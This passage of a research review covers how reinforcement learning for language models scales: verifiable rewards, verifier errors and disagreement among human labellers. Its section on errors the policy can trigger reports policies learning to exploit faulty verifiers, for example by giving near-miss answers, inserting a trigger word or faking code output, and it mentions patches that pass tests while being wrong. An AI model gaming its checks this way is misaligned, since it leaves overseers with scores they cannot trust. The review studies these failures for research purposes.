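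Using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a surprisingly large gain from a change in numerical precision. Separate programs generate the replies and train the model on them, and rounding makes the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training algorithm divides one probability by the other, so it is sensitive to small mismatches.

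The loss function (the formula that turns rewards into updates) also changed the performance ceiling. Under GRPO's clipping rule, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved too far. Khatri and colleagues instead chose CISPO, which caps the token's weight but keeps it in the update.

Other choices, such as how to average the loss across replies and how to normalise advantages, mostly changed the speed. Khatri and colleagues list the selection of training problems among the settings that mainly affect speed, but in their own test the ceiling rose when they dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. The effects also depend on one another. When they reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, the ceilings stayed within the margin of error. Higher precision, which had mattered a lot at first, then made little difference to the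 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout.

Predictability depends on the recipe. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its replies were hitting the length limit. A fitted curve can't predict such a breakdown, so the evidence supports the first premise only for recipes that stay stable.

### How developers reset the ceiling

The ScaleRL formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, and under those conditions training with verifiable rewards saturates too. This is partly because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from problems it always solves or always fails. As training continues, the number of problems it always solves grows, while it still never solves the hardest ones.

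New problems of suitable difficulty restore the mixture of successes and failures. A larger model can restore it on the old problems, because it occasionally solves some that the smaller model never could. Either change starts a new curve, with its own starting point and ceiling. Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, reached a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute.

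Continued progress therefore follows a series of curves, and ScaleRL forecasts only one at a time. Khatri and colleagues leave for future work a law relating the ceiling to model size, pre-training and the supply of problems. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter commentary on the study, concludes that such fits are more useful for choosing between recipes than for learning anything fundamental about models. It also warns that a shortage of harder problems may soon limit open research.

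Curves for both verifiable and preference training can flatten, so a single flattened curve is weak evidence that the two scale differently. How easily a developer can start a new curve matters more. With verifiable rewards, starting one requires new problems and a reliable way to check the answers.

### Larger models and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, examined model size directly. They used GRPO to train 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 maths problems. They measured L, the share of 500 held-out problems that a model failed, and fitted a power law:

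log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

Here N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) measures how efficiently a model turns compute into fewer failures. If *k* were 0.1, for example, ten times the compute would cut a failure rate of 50% to about 40%. Larger models had higher values of *k*, but with diminishing returns:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

A model of size N₀ has half the maximum efficiency, K_max. Efficiency rose little above 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because each of its training steps used less compute, so it could train for more steps.

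Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to the models of up to 32 billion parameters and correctly forecast the efficiency of the largest one. The formula also fit Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. But this power law has no ceiling, unlike the ScaleRL curve. The length of the runs may explain the difference. Tan and colleagues say the straight-line trend holds during the phase of rapid improvement, and the middle of a sigmoid looks almost straight. Extending such a line is risky, as Khatri and colleagues' failed power-law forecast shows.

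Tan and colleagues also trained models on smaller sets of problems repeated more often, keeping the total amount of training constant. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but at 100 the models began to overfit. By this measure, 2,000 problems repeated 25 times could replace 50,000 used once. A shortage of problems is therefore less urgent for a single run than it seems, although repeating easy problems doesn't make them harder.

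The gains carried over to unseen maths tests of varying difficulty, but scores on programming and science questions barely changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on both maths and code, performance on each followed its own predictable curve. The first premise seems to hold separately for each kind of task that developers train on, which is narrower than a claim about general ability.

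### What an improvement costs

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that gains from RL would soon cost too much to pursue, even if they were predictable. He compared two ways of using more compute: training a model for longer with RL, and letting the finished model write more tokens before it answers, known as inference scaling.

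His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on the AIME competition against compute on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more RL compute.

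In a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew roughly 10,000-fold. The rates on the two RL charts imply that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,000 times as much compute on one and 7,000 times as much on the other.

Ord argues that developers could afford such increases only because RL began as a tiny part of training costs. If RL grew from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, total training compute would rise by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He expected cheap RL scaling to produce one or two more jumps in reasoning ability. After that, he thought, most gains would have to come from inference, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

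In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI accepts that the framing is useful but objects that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly and that the data on RL scaling are limited. The second objection is hard to answer, because Ord's training curves come from one company and one competition, and the charts give only relative amounts of compute.

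The exchange rate may also change. Ord's lines describe particular models and recipes, and Khatri and colleagues found that a better recipe or a larger model can shift the whole curve. RL and inference are also not independent, since by Ord's account RL training allowed models to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. Giving a model without RL training 100 times as many tokens would not necessarily have the same effect as training it, so the exchange rate makes most sense between models that have already had substantial RL. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, adds that some recent models continue to improve with more compute per task than they ever used on a task in training. If so, a training run can also improve performance on tasks much longer than those it included.

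Ord's argument is compatible with predictable scaling, since a straight line on a logarithmic chart is easy to extend. He challenges the assumption that compute for RL will keep growing fast enough to matter. If he is right, cost would slow skill training, and value training would not need to improve as quickly to keep up.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems that were previously beyond it or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. A common test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

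Suppose a base model (one that has had only pre-training) solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RLVR, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small values of *k*, but the base models overtook them at large ones. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the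 base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems the learning model could solve.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, which pass@k counts as a success. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that RLVR promotes correct reasoning and reduces such guesses. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand some of the base model's reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Of 25 questions among the hardest it answered correctly, 24 had at least one sound solution. The check was small, but it suggests that guessing doesn't explain the whole pattern. Programming results are also harder to attribute to luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

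Another objection is that the runs were too short. *ProRL*, a 2025 study by Liu, Diao and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps. According to Khatri and colleagues, the run took 16,000 GPU-hours, used several methods to keep training stable and replies varied, and produced solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *ProRL* reported that on some tasks the base model failed in every sample and the trained model always succeeded. A finite number of failures can't show that the base model's chance of success was zero, but raising a negligible chance to near-certainty is a new ability for practical purposes.

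*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) supports a position between these two. In its experiment, a 4-billion-parameter base model wrote solutions to 120 AIME problems, with the RL-trained model's preferred token substituted wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens per solution. The base model's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" produced 35% of the gain.

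RLVR had therefore changed only a few decisions, but it did more than strengthen the base model's existing preferences. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's first choice at the same positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%. A sampling method that strengthens all of the base model's preferences brought no consistent gain on these problems. With 256 attempts, the combination of models also solved more problems than the trained model (67.5% against 61.4%), which suggests that the loss of variety is partly avoidable.

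Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to raise pass@256 directly. Across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points on average, while their method raised it by 9.8. In each of three rounds, the method identified problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained the model on written solutions to 20 of them, and then applied RL to problems in a suitable range of difficulty. The result suggests that very little outside help may be enough to start learning on problems where every attempt had failed. It doesn't show that RL alone can extend a model's range, because a teacher supplied the solutions.

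The first premise doesn't depend on settling the dispute, because it concerns how well models perform. A model that solves a problem on the first attempt is far more useful than one that needs 256, unless someone can easily pick out the right answer. Even on Yue and colleagues' view, there was plenty of room for improvement, because after training with any of six algorithms, a model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. But if they are right about the limit, RLVR's scaling will eventually depend on better base models, and therefore on pre-training.

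### Games and agents

Much recent RL trains models as agents, which take many actions in an environment such as a website or a code repository. Games are a simpler setting for studying long sequences of actions. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small neural networks, not language models, on two games that generate new levels automatically. They gave the networks Elo ratings by comparing their scores on the same levels. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and small runs predicted the results of runs that used up to 100 times as much compute.

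In Craftax, the harder game, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points, which on the usual chess scale means beating the player trained with a tenth of the compute about 78% of the time. The average game score did not extrapolate well, so whether progress looks predictable depends partly on how researchers measure it. Zheng and colleagues also found a range of budgets in Craftax over which the best model size fell as compute rose. From this, they argue that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments.

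For language-model agents, the variety of training environments seems to matter more than the number of attempts. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to expand the training data: more environments, more tasks, and more attempts at the same task in the same environment. It measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, which falls as success rises. The part of this measure that training could remove shrank as a power of each quantity. For an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and code, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments would therefore remove about 25% of the removable part, compared with about 16% for doubling tasks and 7% for doubling attempts.

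He and colleagues found the same order in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain they tested, but they do not claim that the exact exponents generalise. In one comparison, two runs with equal compute differed by 14 percentage points in success rate because they divided their data differently. Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments.

The most valuable kind of variety was a new "world", such as a different code repository or app, with an exponent of 0.44. The exponent was 0.28 for changing the tools or rules within a world, and 0.07 for changing only its content, such as choosing another bug in the same repository. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes also varying the harness, the software through which a model acts.

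The best training algorithm can also change with scale. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with PPO in more than 1,200 runs at the company Scale AI. PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. It made better use of small compute budgets, but at large ones GRPO could match it with less training compute, so a small trial can favour the wrong algorithm for a large run. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO.

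Given these results, the supply of environments is likely to limit agentic training. More compute can produce more attempts, but these were the least valuable of the three kinds of data in He and colleagues' experiments. Models can also generate new environments. He and colleagues found that synthetic environments could outnumber real ones by about 9 to 1 before training began to deteriorate, while synthetic attempts could outnumber real ones by only about 1.4 to 1.

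## Experiments with verifiers that make mistakes

Scaling up RLVR requires a steady supply of problems whose answers a program can check, and these programs make mistakes. The first premise therefore depends on how these mistakes affect training. In most experiments, random errors slow learning or lower final accuracy by a few points. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger do more damage and can stop progress altogether, even if they are rare at first.

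### Answer checkers mostly reject right answers

Comparing a number such as 77 with an answer key is easy, but many answers can take several forms. A checker built from fixed rules may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90° in geometry.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often three popular checkers of maths answers make mistakes. They had language models answer 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets, then compared the checkers' verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which closely matched human verdicts on a sample. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on a harder dataset. On general science questions, one widely used checker accepted only 47% of right answers. The checkers also accepted a smaller share of right answers from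 stronger models, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a standard checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% were right, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't comparable with the 14% of right answers that Huang and colleagues' checkers missed.

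These rejections also waste useful problems. Early in one training run, the checker rejected every solution to about 50% of the problems, while the language models rejected every solution to only 35%. The checker's errors therefore kept GRPO from learning anything from roughly 15% of the problems.

Better engineering would prevent many of these errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of common maths checkers on the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, depending on the configuration.

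### Unit tests mostly accept wrong programs

Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, because they try a program on only a few inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) generated extra tests for HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, and caught many wrong programs that the original tests had passed. Having 80 times as many tests lowered measured pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%.

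They also summarise a 2026 audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. This figure measures how many tasks have a weakness that a determined search can find, not how often wrong patches from ordinary attempts pass. Replacing the tests can create the opposite problem, since 61.9% of the repaired tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the correct patch.

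Even for formal proofs, the clearest case of a verifiable skill, the checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. An audit of five proof benchmarks, also in the review, reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

### Random errors and extra compute

Several experiments deliberately add errors to an accurate verifier. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems and, with a chosen probability, swapped passes and fails for a whole group of solutions. Late in training, the average score on 90 validation problems was within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0 at noise rates of up to 20%, and 2.0 points lower at 30%. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8,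 so a moderate loss is still possible.

Inverting the results of whole groups does fairly little harm. It reverses every advantage in the affected groups, but the intact groups outnumber them, so training still moves in the right direction. Inverting the results of individual solutions instead distorts the comparisons within each group. At a rate of 10%, this lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, compared with 89.1 for whole groups, although the 86.4 comes from only two runs. The researchers also redrew the errors each time the model returned to a problem. A real checker usually makes the same mistake on the same answer every time, and the experiments with injected noise do not cover such repeated errors.

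If random errors only slow learning, extra compute should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They varied the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates independently, each over six levels between 0% and 50%, and allowed 8, 16 or 32 attempts at each problem. They trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, once in each of the 108 resulting configurations. More attempts raised accuracy but did not close the gap between clean and heavily corrupted rewards, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues concluded that extra compute cannot replace a better verifier.

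Their results also support a milder conclusion. For the larger model, they fitted this formula to final accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 0.508 + 0.034 log₂ *r* + 0.565*x* + 0.577*p* − 0.936*x*² − 1.052*p*² − 1.978*xp*

Here *r* is the number of attempts per problem, *x* is the false-positive rate and *p* is the false-negative rate. Each doubling of attempts adds about 3.4 points. Setting both error rates to 30% removes about 1.4 points, which a single doubling would more than make up for. At 40% the loss is about 18 points, and making up for it would take just over five doublings, or roughly 36 times as many attempts.

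In an appendix experiment where the verifier made 30% errors in both directions, the larger model did better with 64 attempts per problem than it did with 4 attempts and a perfect verifier. More compute can therefore recover the accuracy lost to verifier errors, but the amount needed rises steeply as the verifier approaches random guessing. With equal compute, a noisy run still does worse than a clean one.

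The formula is only a rough guide, since it explains about 78% of the variation and implies that a moderate rate of either error alone would raise accuracy by about 8 points. Its coefficients for the two kinds of error are almost the same, so it gives little support to the paper's claim that false negatives are worse. Rad and colleagues found the reverse on programming problems. The experiment varied the number of attempts instead of the length of training, and it included a KL penalty, under which noise should lower final accuracy anyway.

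### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

An error in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies keys that contain mistakes the model tends to make. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own wrong answers as labels and reported surprisingly good results. Zhu and Kang rechecked these labels and found that at least 16% were correct. They removed the correct ones and repeated the training.

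Average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean labels when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. With all the labels wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The model received 149% more reward on average from the wrong labels than from the right ones, because it already tended to give those answers. Training then made it more confident in its mistakes, which Zhu and Kang call a "confirmation bias loop". At 50% noise, none of five modified training algorithms recovered the lost accuracy.

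The word "destructive" fits the extreme case better than the mild one. A loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise is modest, and similar to the 1.4 points that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* measured at 25%. The test on natural errors is more worrying. Zhu and Kang corrected a set of 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries, 62% of which had contained errors. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original labels than on the corrected ones.

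Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used almost the same kind of noise but found that models tolerated more of it. They replaced right answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, training with up to 30% of the labels wrong made little difference. Qwen models continued to improve at maths and science with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, deteriorated when 50% or more were wrong.

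The two studies partly disagree because they judge noisy training by different standards. It can improve a model and still fall short of clean training. Rahman and colleagues emphasise whether the model improves, and Zhu and Kang emphasise how large the shortfall is.

Rahman and colleagues also tried to explain why Llama tolerates noise less well. On maths, it reached its maximum training reward quickly, often with reasoning that did not support its answer, and it fitted wrong labels almost as fast as right ones. This looks more like memorising answers than learning to solve problems. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by about 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved the model substantially, even with 70% of the labels wrong. Tolerance of noise depends on the model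 as well as the verifier, and developers can increase it before reinforcement learning begins.

Results from Qwen models on maths may make RLVR look more robust than it is. Gupta and Joshi report that completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that Qwen had seen the benchmark during pre-training. In the review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

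### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the reply. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program could mark every answer perfectly, so the researchers could train the policy with a faulty verifier and still track the policy's true accuracy. The table shows accuracy on new problems after training.

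| Error in the verifier | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any reply with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
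| Accepts any reply with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic rejections did little lasting harm because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every reply in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

Systematically accepting wrong answers did far more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, the policy learned to give answers that were close enough to pass. After about 50 steps almost every reply earned a reward, so the policy had little left to learn from. Accepting wrong answers that contained the polite word had a similar effect. When the verifier accepted those containing the programming word, the policy began to write something that looked like code and then make up its output. Training reinforced this habit until the policy could barely do the task.

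The difference between the two words comes from the behaviour that accompanies them. Egashira and colleagues measured this with a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average true advantage of the replies that contain it:

C(*t*) = average of A*(*y*) over all replies *y* that contain trigger *t*

A*(*y*) is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give the reply. If C is positive, replies with the trigger tend to be better than average, so rewarding them preserves some skill, and accuracy levels off. If C is negative and the trigger is common at the start, training rewards worse replies and accuracy collapses. A rare trigger with a negative C usually fades before the policy can exploit it.

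The initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In one test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of accepted wrong answers, but training went worse than with the full range. The outcome also depended on how reliably an exploit worked. When the programming word worked only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally.

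Whether a policy can learn to exploit the verifier's errors explains most of the apparent conflict between the experiments. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, so they mainly weaken the signal. But it can learn to produce the kinds of wrong answers that a verifier systematically accepts, and the verifier's error rate then rises during training. Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes fall between these two cases, because they reward particular wrong answers but no single trick that works on every problem.

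Arithmetic with planted errors is artificial, and natural errors may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training models on the original tests for 250 Python problems, about three per problem, with training them on a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Of the 2,821 suspicious programs they rewarded, about 48% were definitely wrong. Yet models trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points less accurate on new problems than models trained on the larger set. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and training did not make these programs more common, which suggests that the models had not learned to exploit the tests. However, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find more to exploit.

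Natural rejections can also lower accuracy more than Egashira and colleagues' results suggest. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer that a rule-based checker rejected. Average accuracy across six maths benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and longer training with the original checker did not close the gap. A policy can change how it formats its answers, but that doesn't help when the checker can't read the answer key.

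### Differences of kind and of degree

Checked rewards and human judgements both contain errors, and the ranges of their error rates overlap. The earlier estimate for a person who marks replies right or wrong was a J of about 0.68, where J is 1 minus the rate of rejecting right answers and the rate of accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers to a set of maths problems and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. The checker that accepted 47% of right answers to general science questions cannot have a J above 0.47. A person might judge answers to those questions more accurately, but would be far slower and more expensive.

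A policy can also learn to exploit a verifier's errors, over-optimising an imperfect score as RLHF policies do with reward models. This risk may grow as developers extend RLVR to subjects where the verifier is a language model. For long, many-action tasks, Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers but no studies of how their errors affect training. The first premise is therefore best supported for short answers and well-tested code. On other tasks, a verifier's faults could cause a scaling curve to flatten or collapse, and the verifier's initial error rate would be a poor predictor of this.

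Checked tasks differ in kind from human feedback on values because they have right answers that don't depend on the verifier, so developers can find and correct errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 16 sample solutions per problem were enough to predict, before training, which test suites would reward wrong programs. Zhu and Kang could correct the database queries and measure the improvement. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier for one step in ten mostly repaired the cases where accuracy had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it for one step in two.

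None of these remedies is available for an essay or a disputed refusal, because there is no perfect verifier to consult.

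## Studies of how people label and disagree

Because there is no perfect verifier for preference labels, developers usually judge a label by whether another person would give the same one. People agree on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of comparisons. Some of the disagreement is error, which more labels would average out. But some of it arises because people have no settled opinion or want different things, and more labels cannot resolve that. The second premise, that preference signals are limited, is therefore partly about data and partly about decisions that more data cannot settle.

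### Agreement with others and with oneself

Early RLHF projects mostly reported that people agreed 60% to 75% of the time on which of two replies was better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers who compared summaries of Reddit posts agreed with one another 72% of the time, about as often as the project's researchers agreed among themselves. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and crowdworkers who gave one overall judgement for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.7% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported higher agreement, 77.3%, among a separate group of labellers who had produced none of the training data.

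People also change their own judgments when asked again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair used personal information about them. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way because the sample was small. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had first called it "slightly better".

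Even so, the result means that people who agree around 70% of the time need not value different things, although judging personalised replies may be harder than judging summaries. Suppose a person has one usual choice for each pair and makes it with the same probability each time. By the formula used earlier for InstructGPT's labellers, a person who agrees with their own earlier choices 68% of the time makes their usual choice 80% of the time. Two such people with the same usual choices would also agree with each other 68% of the time.

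### What agreement statistics measure

Raw agreement overstates reliability, because two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If labellers choose between two replies and pick each side equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.45 and Anthropic's 63% gives 0.26. Chance agreement is lower when there are more options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used comparisons between four texts, for which it is 25%. Agreement of 60% would give a kappa of 0.47 on that task but only 0.20 on pairs.

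Chance agreement also rises when most labels are the same. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four language models to judge whether source documents supported answers to legal questions. The models agreed 84.3% of the time, but they labelled 86% of the answers "fully supported". Judges who assigned that label at random to 86% of answers would agree at least 74% of the time, so kappa is at most about 0.4. Human safety labels have the same problem if harmful replies are rare in the sample.

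Many recent datasets measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which suits graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". The usual version squares the distance between two ratings, so a gap twice as wide counts four times as much. Two annotators who slightly prefer opposite replies therefore count as nearly agreeing, although they would give a reward model opposite labels.

Filtering can raise measured agreement much further. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons collected by the chipmaker Nvidia. Three to five people judged each item, but the developers kept only the three ratings that agreed most and dropped any item on which even those three differed widely. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports weighted kappas calculated from all the individual labels: 0.389 for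 HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, and 0.268 for MultiPref. The datasets differ in other ways, so filtering doesn't explain the whole gap. But a score calculated after filtering leaves out the items on which people differ most.

Agreement also varies with how much the two replies differ. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a summary from an early model with one written by a person, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy after reinforcement learning. The second, harder comparison is more relevant to continued training, which needs judgements between replies from the current policy. If a policy's replies become more alike as it improves, each new label will tend to be less reliable. The drop in agreement supports the second premise more directly than any average agreement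 rate does.

People disagree most about requests in the middle of the harm range and somewhat above it. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite requests at 11 levels of harm, then asked 100 people to rate 150 of the results from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for levels 0.4 to 0.8. One disputed prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

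### Four sources of disagreement

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the answers RLHF collects are not preferences. The table's examples for the first three sources of disagreement come from their paper, and the example for the last comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Source | Example | If the same person judges again |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | A reply merely repeats the user's question. An annotator scores it 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. | The answer often changes |
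| Unclear instructions | One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. | The answer tends to stay the same |
| Unstable or absent opinions | An annotator scores the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. | The answer often changes |
| Different values | Annotators split between a reply that lists ways to discipline a pet physically and one that rejects the practice. | The answer tends to stay the same |

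Asking people the same question twice can therefore reveal slips and missing opinions, but it can't show whether people disagree because the instructions were unclear or because their values differ. To tell which, researchers have to find out what annotators thought the question meant.

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of replies as "diverging" if annotators preferred different replies and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. They then examined 50 diverging pairs from each dataset for causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous requests accounted for 20% and 22%, and errors in the replies for 14% and 24%. Whether to refuse on safety grounds was a cause in 16% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample.

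Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preference instead of annotator error. But they inferred the causes from the replies and did not ask anyone to judge a pair again, so they can't tell whether a preference for short replies, for example, is lasting or temporary. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Even if their conclusion is right, most of these disputes concern style, so they are weak evidence about values.

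Annotators' own explanations seem to conflict with this result. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 90.1% of the written reasons mentioned factors close to the dataset's criteria and only 5.9% mentioned style, which the developers attribute to their instructions to focus on substance. However, the criteria include length, so the conflict is smaller than it appears, and people may leave out reasons they were told to ignore.

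### Testing whether labels record opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had judged the same thing twice, starting with PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored replies from language models. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items, each pair scored by one person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these 136 pairs, the prompt, reply and model were exactly the same.

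The researchers classified these 44 cases by hand. In 25, they judged that the annotator had no real opinion, as with the greeting in the table. They attributed 14 to opinions formed on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Such a reply can look either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like slips, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These figures depend on the researchers' own sense of which subjects people could have opinions about. They cover only inconsistent answers, so they don't show how common missing opinions are among labels in general.

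The second test used the PluriHarms ratings and seven pairs of similar prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words, yet 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a rewording of it 0. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but in 7.9% of cases the annotator rated it more than 15 points less harmful than the milder one.

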